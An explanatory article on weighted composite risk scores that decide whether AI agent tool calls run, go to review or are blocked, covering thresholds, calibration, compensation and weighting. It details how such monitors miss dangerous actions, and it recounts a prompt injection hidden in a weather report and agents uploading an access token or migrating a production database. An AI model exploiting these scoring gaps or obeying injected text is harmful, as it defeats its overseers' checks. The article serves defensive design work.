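# Weighted Composite Risk Scores for AI Agent Actions: Weights, Thresholds, Anomaly Amplification and How They Fail

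## What a composite risk score for agent actions is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools to run commands, edit files, query databases or send messages. A composite risk score is a safeguard between the model and those tools. Before a tool call takes effect, several checks each rate one aspect of its risk, and a formula combines the ratings into a single number. That number determines whether the call goes ahead, waits for review or is blocked.

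The idea predates AI agents. Conventional access control checks whether a user holds a permission. In 2004 JASON, an independent scientific group that advises the US government, proposed that access decisions should explicitly consider how much risk is acceptable. Few systems put this into practice. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary permissions worked well enough for people because most act in good faith, fear the consequences of abuse and can take only a limited number of actions in an hour. Agents work at machine speed and no penalty deters them, so Du and colleagues think the case for measuring the risk of each access is now much stronger.

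### What counts as an action

An action is one step that an agent proposes to take in the world, usually a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information, so a documentation lookup and a bank transfer both count. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system for intercepting tool calls, turns each action into a fixed record containing a category (such as file deletion or network request), the tool's name, a description, the parameters, the raw payload (such as the command text), a time and sometimes a session identifier. The checks can use this record and often the history of earlier actions.

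Where one action ends and the next begins is partly a design choice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent counts a chain of shell commands as one action. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the reviewing model evaluates the script's contents, because the command that runs it may look harmless. A scorer that rated only that command could miss the danger.

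### From a proposed action to a decision

The following example is invented, numbers included. A company runs an agent on its internal data and puts every proposed action through four checks, each of which returns a value from 0 (no concern) to 1 (greatest concern). The checks cover how hard the action would be to undo, how sensitive the data is, how far the action departs from the user's instruction, and whether anything goes to a destination outside the company. The composite score is the weighted sum:

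score = 0.30 × irreversibility + 0.25 × data sensitivity + 0.25 × instruction mismatch + 0.20 × outside destination

If the action is unusual for this agent, the system multiplies the score by 1.5, a step called anomaly amplification. It then compares the result with two thresholds, 0.40 and 0.70. It allows the action if the result is below 0.40, blocks it if the result is 0.70 or higher, and otherwise sends it to a person for review.

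Suppose two agent actions need risk scores. Action A is a routine export of sales figures to an outside reporting service. Action B deletes a table from the production database.

| Check | Weight | A: result | A: contribution | B: result | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 1.0 | 0.300 |
| Data sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Instruction mismatch | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
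| Outside destination | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Composite score | | | 0.285 | | 0.350 |

The system allows the export. If the export had looked unusual, perhaps because it ran at three in the morning, its score would have risen to 0.4275 and a person would have had to review it. The system also allows the deletion (Action B), because low scores on the other factors offset the worst possible score on irreversibility. This effect is known as compensation.

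The checks are fairly standard. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agent interactions, treats data confidentiality and operational irreversibility as separate measures of an action's risk. It ranks sent emails and deleted logs as the most irreversible and repeatable reads as the least. Surapani and colleagues would also have a scorer weigh two factors that the invented company leaves out: whether untrusted content influenced the action, and whether the agent's authority traces back properly to a person.

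Published designs differ more in the parts of the pipeline than in its overall structure. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) adds up points to a maximum of 100. A payment starts at 35 and a read at 0, and a sensitive resource adds 15 while a restricted one adds 45. Odd hours, recent denials and repeated requests add more. At the protocol's standard autonomy level, actions scoring up to 39 go ahead, those scoring 40 to 69 go to a supervisor, and those scoring 70 or more are denied. A payment from a sensitive account therefore scores 50 and waits for a supervisor, while the same payment from a restricted account scores 80 and is denied.

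*SciTrace* (2026) scores the tool calls of agents that do scientific research. A language model makes three judgments, and the formula adds 0.4 if the underlying request is harmful, 0.4 if the call completes a dangerous sequence with earlier calls, and up to 0.2 if the call looks unsafe on its own. The system blocks calls that score above 0.5. If the score is between 0.4 and 0.5, a second model call proposes a safer alternative without human involvement.

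Fernandez's protocol and AEGIS's *AGP-1 Risk Scoring & Decision Thresholds* (2026), a specification for governing agents, both treat unusual behaviour as one more term in the sum. *KYA* (2026) does multiply the score when certain warning signs occur together, by a factor of at least 1 for each combination and at most 2 overall. But *KYA* rates a whole agent, so it is only an indirect precedent for multiplying the score of a single action.

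### Why designers choose this form

The main attraction of a composite risk score is that it allows graded decisions. Deploying to production deserves more scrutiny than reading public documentation, and a score with two thresholds allows a middle outcome between yes and no. Graded decisions don't require a weighted sum, though. The system of Du and colleagues keeps separate running totals of tool calls, of calls that write or execute something, and of text processed, and compares each total with its own limit without adding them together.

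Adding a few numbers also takes little time. Fernandez reports a median of under one microsecond per decision, which covers looking up point values and counts, with no machine learning involved. When a language model supplies the check results, the checks take much longer than the addition. *SciTrace* lengthened complete research runs by 37 to 44 percent, depending on the model, mostly through extra model calls. Some of those calls were for safety reasoning between stages of the research, outside the score.

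Then there is the audit trail. AEGIS works through the case of an agent that queries a security log in production at 3 a.m. Five factors, each on a scale from 0 to 10, enter the sum:

- past failures, 0.4 with weight 0.30
- distrust of the agent, 2.0 with weight 0.25
- sensitivity of the capability, 5.0 with weight 0.20
- behavioural anomaly, 7.0 with weight 0.15
- warnings from other organisations, 2.0 with weight 0.10

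The total is 2.87, which under this specification lets the query run with extra monitoring. The score applies to a single request, although two of the factors describe the agent making it. The log records every factor and the total, so an auditor can see months later that the odd hour contributed the most. Fernandez deliberately gives up expressiveness for this kind of traceability, so the same request in the same state always gets the same score. An auditor can easily verify the arithmetic from such a log, but it doesn't include any reason for the weights.

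### Hard rules and direct judgment by a model

A hard rule, such as "Never send personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval", decides the outcome regardless of the composite score. Surapani and colleagues insist that a score must not replace such rules, and would use it only to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging. AEGIS also runs its policy rules first. A denial is final, and the score can only make the treatment of a permitted action stricter. *AIRGuard* (2026) follows the same principle but uses a coarse risk label instead of a number. A high label can send an action to a sandbox or stop it, but an action the rules don't cover isn't permitted just because its label is low.

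Rules alone can be too restrictive. Legitimate work often depends on what an agent discovers along the way, and Du and colleagues point out that strict limits can stop that work along with the attack. Their system therefore blocks a call outright if it breaks an explicit constraint, such as by emailing the wrong recipient. If a running total passes its limit, the system only holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider.

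The other alternative is to let a language model make the whole decision. In the auto mode that Anthropic describes, read-only tools and edits inside the project skip review. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model with a written list of things to block and exceptions to allow. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer with a bias towards blocking, and a slower pass reasons about the action only if the first pass flags it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross the sandbox boundary.

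This approach is already in production. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of the company's plans started in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Permission rules, except some very broad ones, still run before the classifier, and a category of hard denials covers sending code or secrets outside. A model that judges directly can consider context that nobody wrote a check for, such as whether "clean up old branches" meant the copies on the user's own machine or the shared ones. But it has no fixed set of weighted parts that someone could inspect or adjust one at a time. The two designs are not sharply distinct, since in *SciTrace* a model makes the judgments and the formula only adds them up.

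### Counting the errors

All of these safeguards stop some harmless actions and let some harmful ones through. Counting either kind of mistake requires labelled actions, which someone has judged harmful or harmless by a stated standard. Anthropic's incident log has real examples of harm, including an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and one that attempted to migrate a production database.

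Suppose somebody labels 10,000 proposed actions and compares the labels with the system's decisions. The counts in this example are also invented. An action counts as flagged if the system sends it to review or blocks it.

| | Flagged | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 |

Five quantities follow from the table:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the system flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2 percent.
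- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that it does not flag: 20 of 100, or 20 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful: 80 of 278, or about 29 percent.
- The flag rate is the share of all actions that the system flags: 278 of 10,000, or about 2.8 percent.
- The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, whatever the system does: 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent.

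The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. Here only 2 percent of harmless actions get flagged, but most flags are false alarms because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones.

When comparing systems, a verdict that lets the action run is not a flag in this sense, which excludes the "warn" verdict in *AgentTrust* and the monitored band in AEGIS. Review does count, even if the reviewer then approves. In Fernandez's five-step demonstration, text hidden in a weather report instructed an agent to send money to an attacker. The agent tried twice, and the protocol denied both transfers at 80 points. It then denied the user's own transfer of $50 to a savings account, also at 80, because the score depended only on the type of operation and the class of account, not on the amount or recipient. Fernandez notes that a real deployment would class the savings account as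 merely sensitive, for a score of 50. The transfer would then be sent for review instead of denied, which is milder but still a false positive.

### A score is not a probability

A score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, so the formula alone doesn't justify reading action B's score of 0.35 as a 35 percent chance of harm. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) gives the usual definition of calibration: for every score r that occurs, a share r of the cases with that score must turn out positive. If the company's scores were calibrated, 35 percent of the actions that scored 0.35 would be harmful.

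A score is calibrated for a particular population of cases, and calibration is different from the ability to tell cases apart. If 1 percent of actions are harmful, a system that gives every action a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful actions from safe ones. A score can also reliably rank dangerous actions above safe ones even though its values don't match how often harm occurs. For this reason, *STARS* (2026), which scores only an agent's skill invocations, lists ranking and calibration as separate uses of its score.

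The difference matters as soon as someone sets a threshold. Write τ for the threshold below which the system allows actions, S for the score, m(S) for the true share of harmful actions at that score, and R(τ) for the share of harmful actions among everything below the threshold. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) derives the identity

R(τ) = E[S | S < τ] + E[m(S) − S | S < τ]

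The first term is the average score of the allowed actions, which must be lower than τ. The second is the average amount by which the true risk exceeds the scores. With perfect calibration the second term is zero, so the share of allowed actions that are harmful cannot exceed τ. Without calibration this limit does not hold, and the share can be well above τ if low-scoring actions are riskier than their scores indicate.

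The invented company's score is not a probability, since an unusual action with the worst result on every check would score 1.5. If 0.40 meant a 40 percent chance of harm, hardly anyone would let an action at 0.39 run without review. The thresholds make sense only as cut-offs on an arbitrary scale. Such a scale might be good enough if it put actions in the right order, but this one ranks the unusual export, at 0.43, above the deletion of a production table.

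Small changes to the weights or the multiplier would reverse these outcomes. With a weight of 0.40 on irreversibility and 0.20 on each of the other checks, the deletion scores 0.44 and goes to review. With a multiplier of 1.4, the unusual export scores 0.399 and goes through.

Published specifications have the same problem. In one of AEGIS's test cases, a night-time query in production should score between 5 and 8 and go to a human. But the published formula gives only about 3.1, even with the anomaly factor at its maximum, so the query would run. That calculation uses the test's values and the trust score that the neighbouring test gives the same analyst. Either the weights or the expected result is wrong, and the specification gives no way to tell which. Similarly, nothing in the invented company's example justifies a weight of 0.30 on irreversibility, a multiplier of 1.5, or a threshold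 of 0.40.

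## Combining several checks into one number

In the invented company's score, the worst result on irreversibility adds only 0.30, but human review starts at 0.40. The other three checks have smaller weights, so no single check can trigger review unless the action also looks unusual. This happens partly because of the weights, whose origins the next section covers, and partly because the score adds the checks together.

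### Adding points and taking averages

Fernandez uses the simplest form, a sum with a ceiling:

risk score = min(100, B + F_res + F_ctx + F_hist + F_anom)

B is the starting value for the type of operation, and F_res depends on how sensitive the resource is. F_ctx covers the circumstances of the request, with example values of 20 points for a network address outside the company and 15 for odd hours. F_hist covers the agent's last 24 hours and adds 20 points for a recent denial and 15 for an abnormal request frequency. F_anom adds up to 30 points for unusual patterns.

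With all these values at their highest, a payment from a restricted account would score 180 points, which the ceiling cuts to 100. The ceiling never changes a decision, because denial starts at 70. It only removes the ranking among requests that the protocol denies anyway.

A points system makes it easy to see which findings are enough on their own to trigger review. A restricted resource adds 45 points and review starts at 40, so even a plain read of restricted data goes to a supervisor. A payment adds 35, so a payment involving a public resource goes through if nothing else adds points.

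Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, take a weighted average instead. Their framework scores an agent's action on several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and can score each dimension in several contexts. Write s for the score of one dimension in one context (from 0 to 1), p for the weight of that context within the dimension, and u for the weight of the dimension. The result, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

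γ = 100 × Σ u × (Σ p × s) / Σ u

The inner sum averages over contexts and the outer sum averages over dimensions. In the sample bands, an action scoring below 30 goes ahead, one between 30 and 60 gets some safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a human. In the only worked example, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted site. The action scores 58, mainly because of consent (0.80) and autonomy (0.72), so the agent stops to confirm the user's email address and identity. Satta Chiris and Mishra report no error rates.

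Dividing by the total weight means that each added dimension reduces the influence of the others, which doesn't happen with a plain sum. Suppose all dimensions have equal weight, one scores 1 and the rest score 0. With three dimensions, the action scores 33 and gets a safeguard. With four, it scores 25 and goes ahead, although nothing about the action has changed. This matters because the framework lets a language model propose new dimensions while the agent is running.

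The suggested weights have a similar effect. Satta Chiris and Mishra's example split gives 50 percent to universal dimensions such as transparency and fairness, 40 percent to field-specific ones, and 10 percent to risks specific to the action. Under that split, the worst possible results on all the action-specific risks contribute a total of 10 points, far short of the 30 at which the first safeguard applies.

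### Multiplying, and taking the maximum

Risk analysts often define risk as likelihood times severity. Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent*, apply this to text that is about to leave a web browser. Their system estimates the likelihood L that sending the text would violate the destination site's privacy policy, and then computes

risk = min(1, L × S × M_T), where S = min(1, S_d × M_tr × M_p × M_b)

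The severity, S, starts from the sensitivity of the data (S_d) and changes with the recipient (M_tr), the purpose (M_p) and whether the user started the transfer (M_b). M_T adjusts for the policy's transparency. Depending on the risk, the system sends the text unchanged, rewrites it to remove personal details, or blocks it. A language model may help estimate L in uncertain cases, but the formula determines which action the system takes.

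Yang and colleagues tested whether context changes the outcome by running the same 200 texts through the formula in four settings, with L fixed at 0.7. When the texts went to the site itself for an ordinary function, the mean risk was 0.119 and the system allowed all 200. When they went to a service provider for analytics, the mean was 0.413 and the system rewrote 98 percent. When they went to an advertising network in the background, the system blocked 99.5 percent. The experiment had no labels for which transfers were harmful, so it shows that the formula responds to context but gives no false positive or miss rate.

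A ceiling inside a formula can hide differences in risk. Transfers to an advertising network and to a data broker had the same mean risk, 0.909, although the data broker setting was meant to be worse. This is probably because severity had already reached its limit of 1 in both. It makes little difference here, since the system blocks nearly everything in either case.

A product makes sense if L is a good estimate, because a severe outcome that almost never happens may deserve less attention than a moderate one that happens often. But one factor near zero makes the whole product small. If a confused agent gives a plausible-sounding reason for deleting a table, the estimated likelihood of a problem may be 0.1, which limits the risk to about 0.1 however bad the deletion would be.

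The maximum goes to the other extreme:

score = max(r₁, r₂, …, r_k)

where r₁ to r_k are the results of the checks. Nothing can offset a high result. Yang and colleagues use a maximum in two places, neither of which is the risk score itself. The most sensitive item in a transfer determines the thresholds for all of it, so one health record in a long form is enough to bring in the rules for health data. And after rewriting a text, the system has a simulated attacker guess the hidden details. It rewrites more heavily if the attacker's most confident guess passes a limit.

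That second use shows the main weakness of taking a maximum, which is that the least reliable input can decide the result. The attacker sometimes makes confident guesses with no basis in the original text, so the system ignores any guess that shares no content word with it. When Yang and colleagues switched this filter off, the system rewrote texts more heavily and took longer, and the texts were less useful but no more private.

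The same problem grows with the number of checks. If each check wrongly gives a high result for 5 percent of harmless actions, and the mistakes are independent, then 18.5 percent of harmless actions (1 − 0.95⁴) get a high result from at least one of four checks. With ten checks, the figure is 40 percent.

### Compensation in a published score

The Skill Agentic Risk Score, which Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, introduce, shows how far compensation can go. It scores a skill, meaning a package of instructions and code that an agent can install, and not a single action. A language model gives the skill five ratings from 0 to 3, and the formula is

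score = (2 × hijackability + 1.5 × data sensitivity + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × reach + 2 × chaining) / 2.7

Hijackability is how easily outside text can redirect the skill. Reach is how many people or systems an exploit would affect, and chaining is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others. Dividing by 2.7 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. Skills that score up to 3.9 count as benign, those from 4.0 to 6.9 as suspicious, and those at 7.0 or above as potentially malicious.

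A skill that handles private keys and does things nobody can undo can get 3 for data sensitivity, 3 for irreversibility and 0 for everything else. Its score is then 9/2.7 = 3.3, which counts as benign. A skill with the top rating on both hijackability and irreversibility, and 0 for the rest, scores 10.5/2.7 = 3.9 and also counts as benign. Of the ten possible pairs of top ratings, only the three that include neither data sensitivity nor irreversibility are enough to make a skill suspicious when the other ratings are 0. However, even a 1 on hijackability, reach or chaining would raise the private-key skill's score to 4.1 and make it suspicious.

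Compensation did not hurt the results that Hossain and colleagues report. Their system flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 benign ones in a test on skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent platform OpenClaw. The average ratings suggest why. In all seven categories of malicious skill, hijackability averaged at least 2.0 and chaining at least 1.8. Putting the averages through the formula gives scores between 5.1 and 6.6 for the malicious categories and 1.7 for the benign skills. So the test seems to have contained few skills that were dangerous in only one or two ways, which are the ones a weighted sum is likely to miss.

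There are other reasons to doubt the perfect result. The labels came from the marketplace's own review system, so the test partly measures agreement with that earlier review. Running the skills in a sandbox confirmed harmful behaviour in only six of the 78. The published figures also conflict. They give a precision of 0.80 for skills that abuse privileges, but a system with no false alarms would have a precision of 1.

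The results also depended heavily on which model did the rating. With the formula unchanged, four models flagged 95, 78, 43 and 35 percent of a fixed set of skills. If that set is the same 100 skills, only the model that flagged 78 percent could have produced the perfect result; the one that flagged 95 percent must have flagged at least 17 benign skills, and the one that flagged 35 percent must have missed at least 43 malicious ones.

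### Arithmetic on ratings

The ratings in this score are ordinal, meaning they show order but not the distance between levels. For irreversibility, 0 means read-only, 1 means there is a clear way to undo the action, 2 means only a partial rollback is possible, and 3 means permanent. A weighted sum assumes that going from 0 to 1 adds as much risk as going from 2 to 3, which nobody has shown.

The assumption can decide which of two skills ranks higher. A skill with a 1 on all five ratings scores 9/2.7 = 3.3, the same as the skill with the private keys, but this tie depends on how the published version numbers its levels. Changing the top level from 3 to 5 would keep the levels in the same order but give the skill with the private keys a weighted sum of 15 against 9. Numbering the levels 0, 2, 2.5 and 3 would also keep their order but put the first skill ahead, 18 to 9.

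One way around this is to score combinations of ratings directly, as in version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. According to Hossain and colleagues, CVSS sorts a flaw's ratings into six groups, each with a few levels. It then looks up the resulting combination in a table of 270 scores and makes a small downward correction. Someone has to fill in such a table, but that is manageable for a few checks. The invented company's four checks with three levels each would give 81 combinations, and "permanent, in production, nothing else wrong" could have its own entry.

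But a table can't make up for missing inputs. CVSS has no rating for how easily a skill can be hijacked or combined with others. Malicious skills that install unverified software averaged 2.3 out of 10 on CVSS, while their average ratings on the five-part score work out to about 5.1.

### Counting one fact twice

If two checks respond to the same fact, a sum counts that fact twice. Hijackability and chaining may be an example. Their averages are identical to two decimal places in five of the seven malicious categories of Hossain and colleagues, and differ by at most 0.2 in the other two. Matching averages don't prove that the ratings agree for individual skills, but agreement would be unsurprising, because one model assigns both ratings after reading the same files. A skill that passes outside text straight to a shell is both easy to hijack and useful in a longer attack. If the two ratings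 measure the same thing, it has 4 of the 9 units of weight, while irreversibility has 1.5.

A check's influence also depends on how much its ratings vary. A check that gives nearly every case the same result hardly affects the ranking, whatever its weight. When Qwen2.5-32B did the rating, irreversibility had a standard deviation of 0.88 and hijackability one of 0.57. Multiplied by their weights, these become 1.32 and 1.14, so irreversibility moved the score more despite its lower weight. With Mixtral-8x7B, the weighted figures were 0.95 and 1.80, so hijackability moved the score more. A check's actual influence, or effective weight, can therefore change when someone replaces the model that does the rating. A full calculation would also include the correlations between ratings, which would increase the influence of any pair that rises and falls together.

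In the protocol Fernandez describes, denials count towards both the history term and the anomaly term. A payment from a sensitive account scores 50 points, but one recent denial raises that to 70 through the history term alone. The protocol then denies the payment outright, which adds another denial to the record. A single mistaken denial can therefore lead to more.

### Sums that grow with the number of tools

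A sum can also grow because it has more terms. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) calls this the dominance problem. The paper scores whole agents in a bank rather than individual actions. The simple formula it criticises multiplies an agent's potential impact (1 to 10) by its autonomy (1 to 5), then adds points for each tool, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for something irreversible such as a wire transfer.

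For example, an agent that indexes logs and documents has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools, so it scores 2 × 1 + 60 × 0.5 = 32. By the same formula, an agent that values collateral scores 29 and one that raises alerts about breached limits scores 30.5. The log indexer outranks both because it has a long list of harmless tools.

Narayanan and Nagaraj fix this by limiting the tool points to 20 and blending the two parts:

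score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × min(tool points, 20)

The indexer now scores 9.2, well below the 15.2 at which the middle risk tier begins. Tools can contribute at most 8 points, so they cannot move an agent out of the lowest tier on their own.

But the limit applies to dangerous tools as well as harmless ones. Four wire-transfer tools earn 20 points, the same as the indexer's sixty read-only tools after the limit is applied. An agent with ten wire-transfer tools and the indexer's low ratings for impact and autonomy would also score 9.2 and land in the lowest tier. The formula depends on a business owner noticing that an agent able to wire money can't have an impact rating of 2.

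Action scores have the dominance problem whenever a formula adds points for each item an action affects. If the invented company added 0.05 for every file changed, reformatting 20 files would add 1.0, nearly three times the total score for deleting the production table.

### What the remedies cost

Any remedy for compensation has to catch Action B, the deletion of the production table, without flagging a lot of harmless work. A third invented action, Action C, helps to test this by publishing an approved page on the company's public website. It scores 1.0 for outside destination, 0.1 for irreversibility and 0 for the other two checks, giving a weighted sum of 0.23. The table compares the three actions, with review still starting at 0.40 and blocking at 0.70.

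| Method | A: routine export | B: table deletion | C: public web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.285, allow | 0.35, allow | 0.23, allow |
| Instruction mismatch × highest other check | 0.05, allow | 0.10, allow | 0, allow |
| Maximum | 0.5, review | 1.0, block | 1.0, block |
| Geometric mean of safety | 0.30, allow | 1.0, block | 1.0, block |
| Sum, plus review if the results are very uneven | allow | review | review |
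| Sum, plus review if any check reaches 0.9 | allow | review | review |
| Sum, plus a hard rule on production deletions | allow | review | allow |

Multiplying the scores ranks the three actions sensibly but would need much lower thresholds. Taking the maximum flags the deletion, but it also flags everything else.

A geometric mean multiplies its inputs instead of adding them. Applied directly to the results it would make things worse, because B has a 0 for outside destination and its score would be 0. It has to work on safety, which is 1 minus the risk on each check:

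score = 1 − (1 − r₁)^w₁ × (1 − r₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − r_k)^w_k

where w₁ to w_k are the weights. If B's irreversibility were 0.8, its score would be 0.41, just enough for review. At 1.0 the product is zero and the score is 1, so the system blocks the action. The trouble is that this happens with any check at 1.0, however small its weight. A check that can only answer yes or no would block every action for which the answer is yes, including Action C.

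Satta Chiris and Mishra keep the average and add a measure of how uneven the results are. They multiply the weighted standard deviation by 200 to get a number from 0 to 100. Action A scores 31 on this measure, B scores 85 and C scores 77. They recommend a targeted review of the outliers when an action has a low average and a high variance. They don't say what counts as high variance, so the table uses an invented limit of 60, which flags B but also C. A limit of 80 would separate the two, but mainly because irreversibility has a larger weight than outside destination.

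The variance also adds no information to the weighted average when checks return only yes or no. It equals m × (1 − m), where m is that average on a scale from 0 to 1, so a rule about variance is just another threshold on the same score.

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem using the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. It gives a patient points for seven measurements, including pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate. Most are scored from 0 to 3. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent response, but so does a 3 on any single measurement. A clinician must therefore assess a patient with very low blood pressure and otherwise normal readings, even though the total is only 3.

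Applied to agents, the rule might send an action to review whenever any check scores 0.9 or higher, whatever the composite score. Action B's composite score is still 0.35, but a person now reviews it because its irreversibility score is 1.0. Action A's highest score on any check is 0.5, so the export still goes ahead. Unlike with the maximum, moderate results don't trigger this rule, and it never blocks an action by itself.

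The new rule adds more false alarms when more harmless actions have an extreme result. Of the 10,000 invented actions in the previous section, the system allowed 9,702 harmless ones and missed 20 harmful ones. Suppose 3 percent of those harmless actions reach 0.9 on some check, and the new rule catches 8 of the 20 missed harmful actions. The miss rate falls from 20 to 12 percent, but the false positive rate rises from 2 to 4.9 percent. Reviewers get about 291 more false alarms, or about 36 for each additional harmful action caught.

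The ratings from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough test on real material, though again for skills and not actions. The 22 benign skills averaged 0.14 for irreversibility, 0.32 for data sensitivity and 0.05 for reach, so at most one can have had a 3 for irreversibility, at most two for data sensitivity and none for reach. A single-rating rule on these three checks would have flagged no more than 3 of the 22. The averages for hijackability and chaining are higher, and as many as six benign skills could have had a 3 for hijackability and seven for chaining. Such a rule would make sense only for checks on which harmless cases rarely get a 3. For individual actions, even irreversibility may not be such a check, since agents routinely delete temporary files.

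A hard rule can be more specific. If 20 of the 9,702 harmless actions are planned deletions in the production database, a rule that sends every such deletion to a person adds 20 false alarms instead of 291. The rule does best in the table because someone wrote it for Action B, and it would not catch an agent that overwrites a shared code branch.

Narayanan and Nagaraj show why a rule sometimes has to replace the threshold. They want to block any agent that depends on one that has failed its tests. Each failed or blocked agent further up the chain adds penalty points to an agent's total. In their simulation of 17 agents, a report formatter downstream of a failure has 29.8 points, while a credit agent unaffected by the failure has 33.8 because its work is inherently riskier. No threshold on the total can block the formatter and leave the credit agent running, so they block on the dependency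 itself and keep the total as a measure of severity. The drawback was that one failure stopped six other agents, all of which had passed their own tests.

When a hard rule depends on the score's own decisions, the score's mistakes can trigger it. In the protocol that Fernandez describes, three denials within ten minutes lock the agent out, regardless of how its next requests score. In the weather-report demonstration, the third denial mistakenly blocked the user's own transfer and locked the agent out for 300 seconds.

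## Choosing weights without labelled actions

Sums, averages and geometric means all need weights. A designer with enough labelled actions could fit the weights to the labels. Without enough labels, the weights have to come from someone's judgment or from patterns in the checks' results.

### Weights that designers simply state

AEGIS gives a short rationale for each of its thresholds but none for its five weights. Each factor runs from 0 to 10, so its weight sets the maximum it can add to the score.

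| Factor | Weight | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Past failures | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Distrust of the agent | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Sensitivity of the capability | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Behavioural anomaly | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Warnings from other organisations | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The most extreme anomaly therefore adds 1.5 points out of 10, and AEGIS lets any action scoring up to 2.0 run immediately. Human review starts above 5.0. No single factor can push a score above 5.0, and the only pair that can is past failures and distrust. Suppose a trusted agent (trust score 0.95) with no recent failures deletes production data, and sensitivity and anomaly both score 10. The total is 3.6, so the deletion runs with extra monitoring.

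More than half of the weight goes to the agent's record and reputation, and only a fifth to what the action can do. This suits an agent less well than a person whose habits change slowly, because an agent with a clean record can still follow an instruction hidden in the next web page it reads.

The specification's own test case, a night-time query that should go to a human, scores about 3.1 with the specified weights and would score only 3.9 with equal weights. Raising the score above 5.0 would require increasing the anomaly weight from 0.15 to about 0.39 and reducing the other weights in proportion.

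Tannenbaum's *AEGIS Risk Scoring Algorithm* (2026), a companion document from the same project with the same date, uses yet another set of weights. It adds up points to a maximum of 100. The capability and the resource can each contribute up to 25, the agent's trustworthiness 20, and the environment and the agent's history 15 each. These maximums act as weights, so half of the total depends on what the action does and what it touches. Tannenbaum explains many individual values, such as a low score for reading files because reading changes nothing, but he doesn't explain the maximums. He also says that the algorithm adjusts its scores based on outcomes, lowering them when a human later approves a denied request and raising them when an allowed request turns out to break policy, but he doesn't say by how much.

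Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* describes a commercial score for whole agents, not single actions. Each type of risk that the product detects adds 100 points if it is critical, 50 if high, 25 if medium and 10 if low. The company explains that the labels reflect potential impact, which justifies the order of the values but not their sizes. Agents with 75 to 149 points count as High and those with 150 or more as Critical, so either one critical risk or three medium ones would make an agent High.

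The company then averages the agents' scores across a platform, giving critical agents a weight of 64, high ones 16, medium ones 4 and low ones 1, so that dangerous agents have more influence. One of its examples has two critical agents averaging 180 points and 300 low-risk agents at 10 points each. The weighted sum is 2 × 180 × 64 + 300 × 10 = 26,040, and dividing by the total weight of 428 gives 60.8, which is Medium. The company instead published a sum of 60,600 and a score of 141.6, which is High. For this platform to count as High, critical agents would need a weight of at least 93.

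### Asking experts in a structured way

Decision analysts have more careful methods for turning expert judgment into weights. Many analysts weight criteria by importance alone, but the right weight also depends on how far each criterion can vary (Parnell and Trainor, 2009).

British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), illustrates the point with a family choosing a car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing between them. The guidance recommends swing weighting, which works as follows:

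1. For each criterion, the group considers the swing from the worst option to the best.
2. It picks the swing that matters most and gives it 100 points.
3. It compares every other swing with that one. A swing that matters half as much gets 50 points.
4. It divides each number by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

The invented company could ask its security staff to do this. Suppose they decide that going from an easily undone action to a permanent one matters most, and give it 100 points. They give 80 to the full range of data sensitivity, 80 to instruction mismatch and 70 to outside destination. Dividing each by the total of 330 gives weights of 0.30, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.21, close to those in the running example.

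An options appraisal starts with a fixed list of options, but nobody can list everything an agent might do, so the experts have to describe the ends of each scale in words instead. The swing on data sensitivity is far larger if 1.0 means every customer's medical records than if it means one customer's address. A weight is meaningful only with those descriptions, so anyone who redefines the scale has to ask the experts for weights again.

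Pairwise comparison is an alternative. In Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, experts judge how many times more important one criterion is than another, for every pair. Suppose they rate irreversibility as twice as important as data sensitivity and three times as important as outside destination, and data sensitivity as twice as important as outside destination. These answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply a ratio of 1.5 for the last pair. The method finds the weights that fit best (here about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16) and measures the inconsistency, so the experts can reconsider their answers if it is large. Nothing in the method reminds experts to consider the range of each criterion, so whoever writes the questions has to include that reminder.

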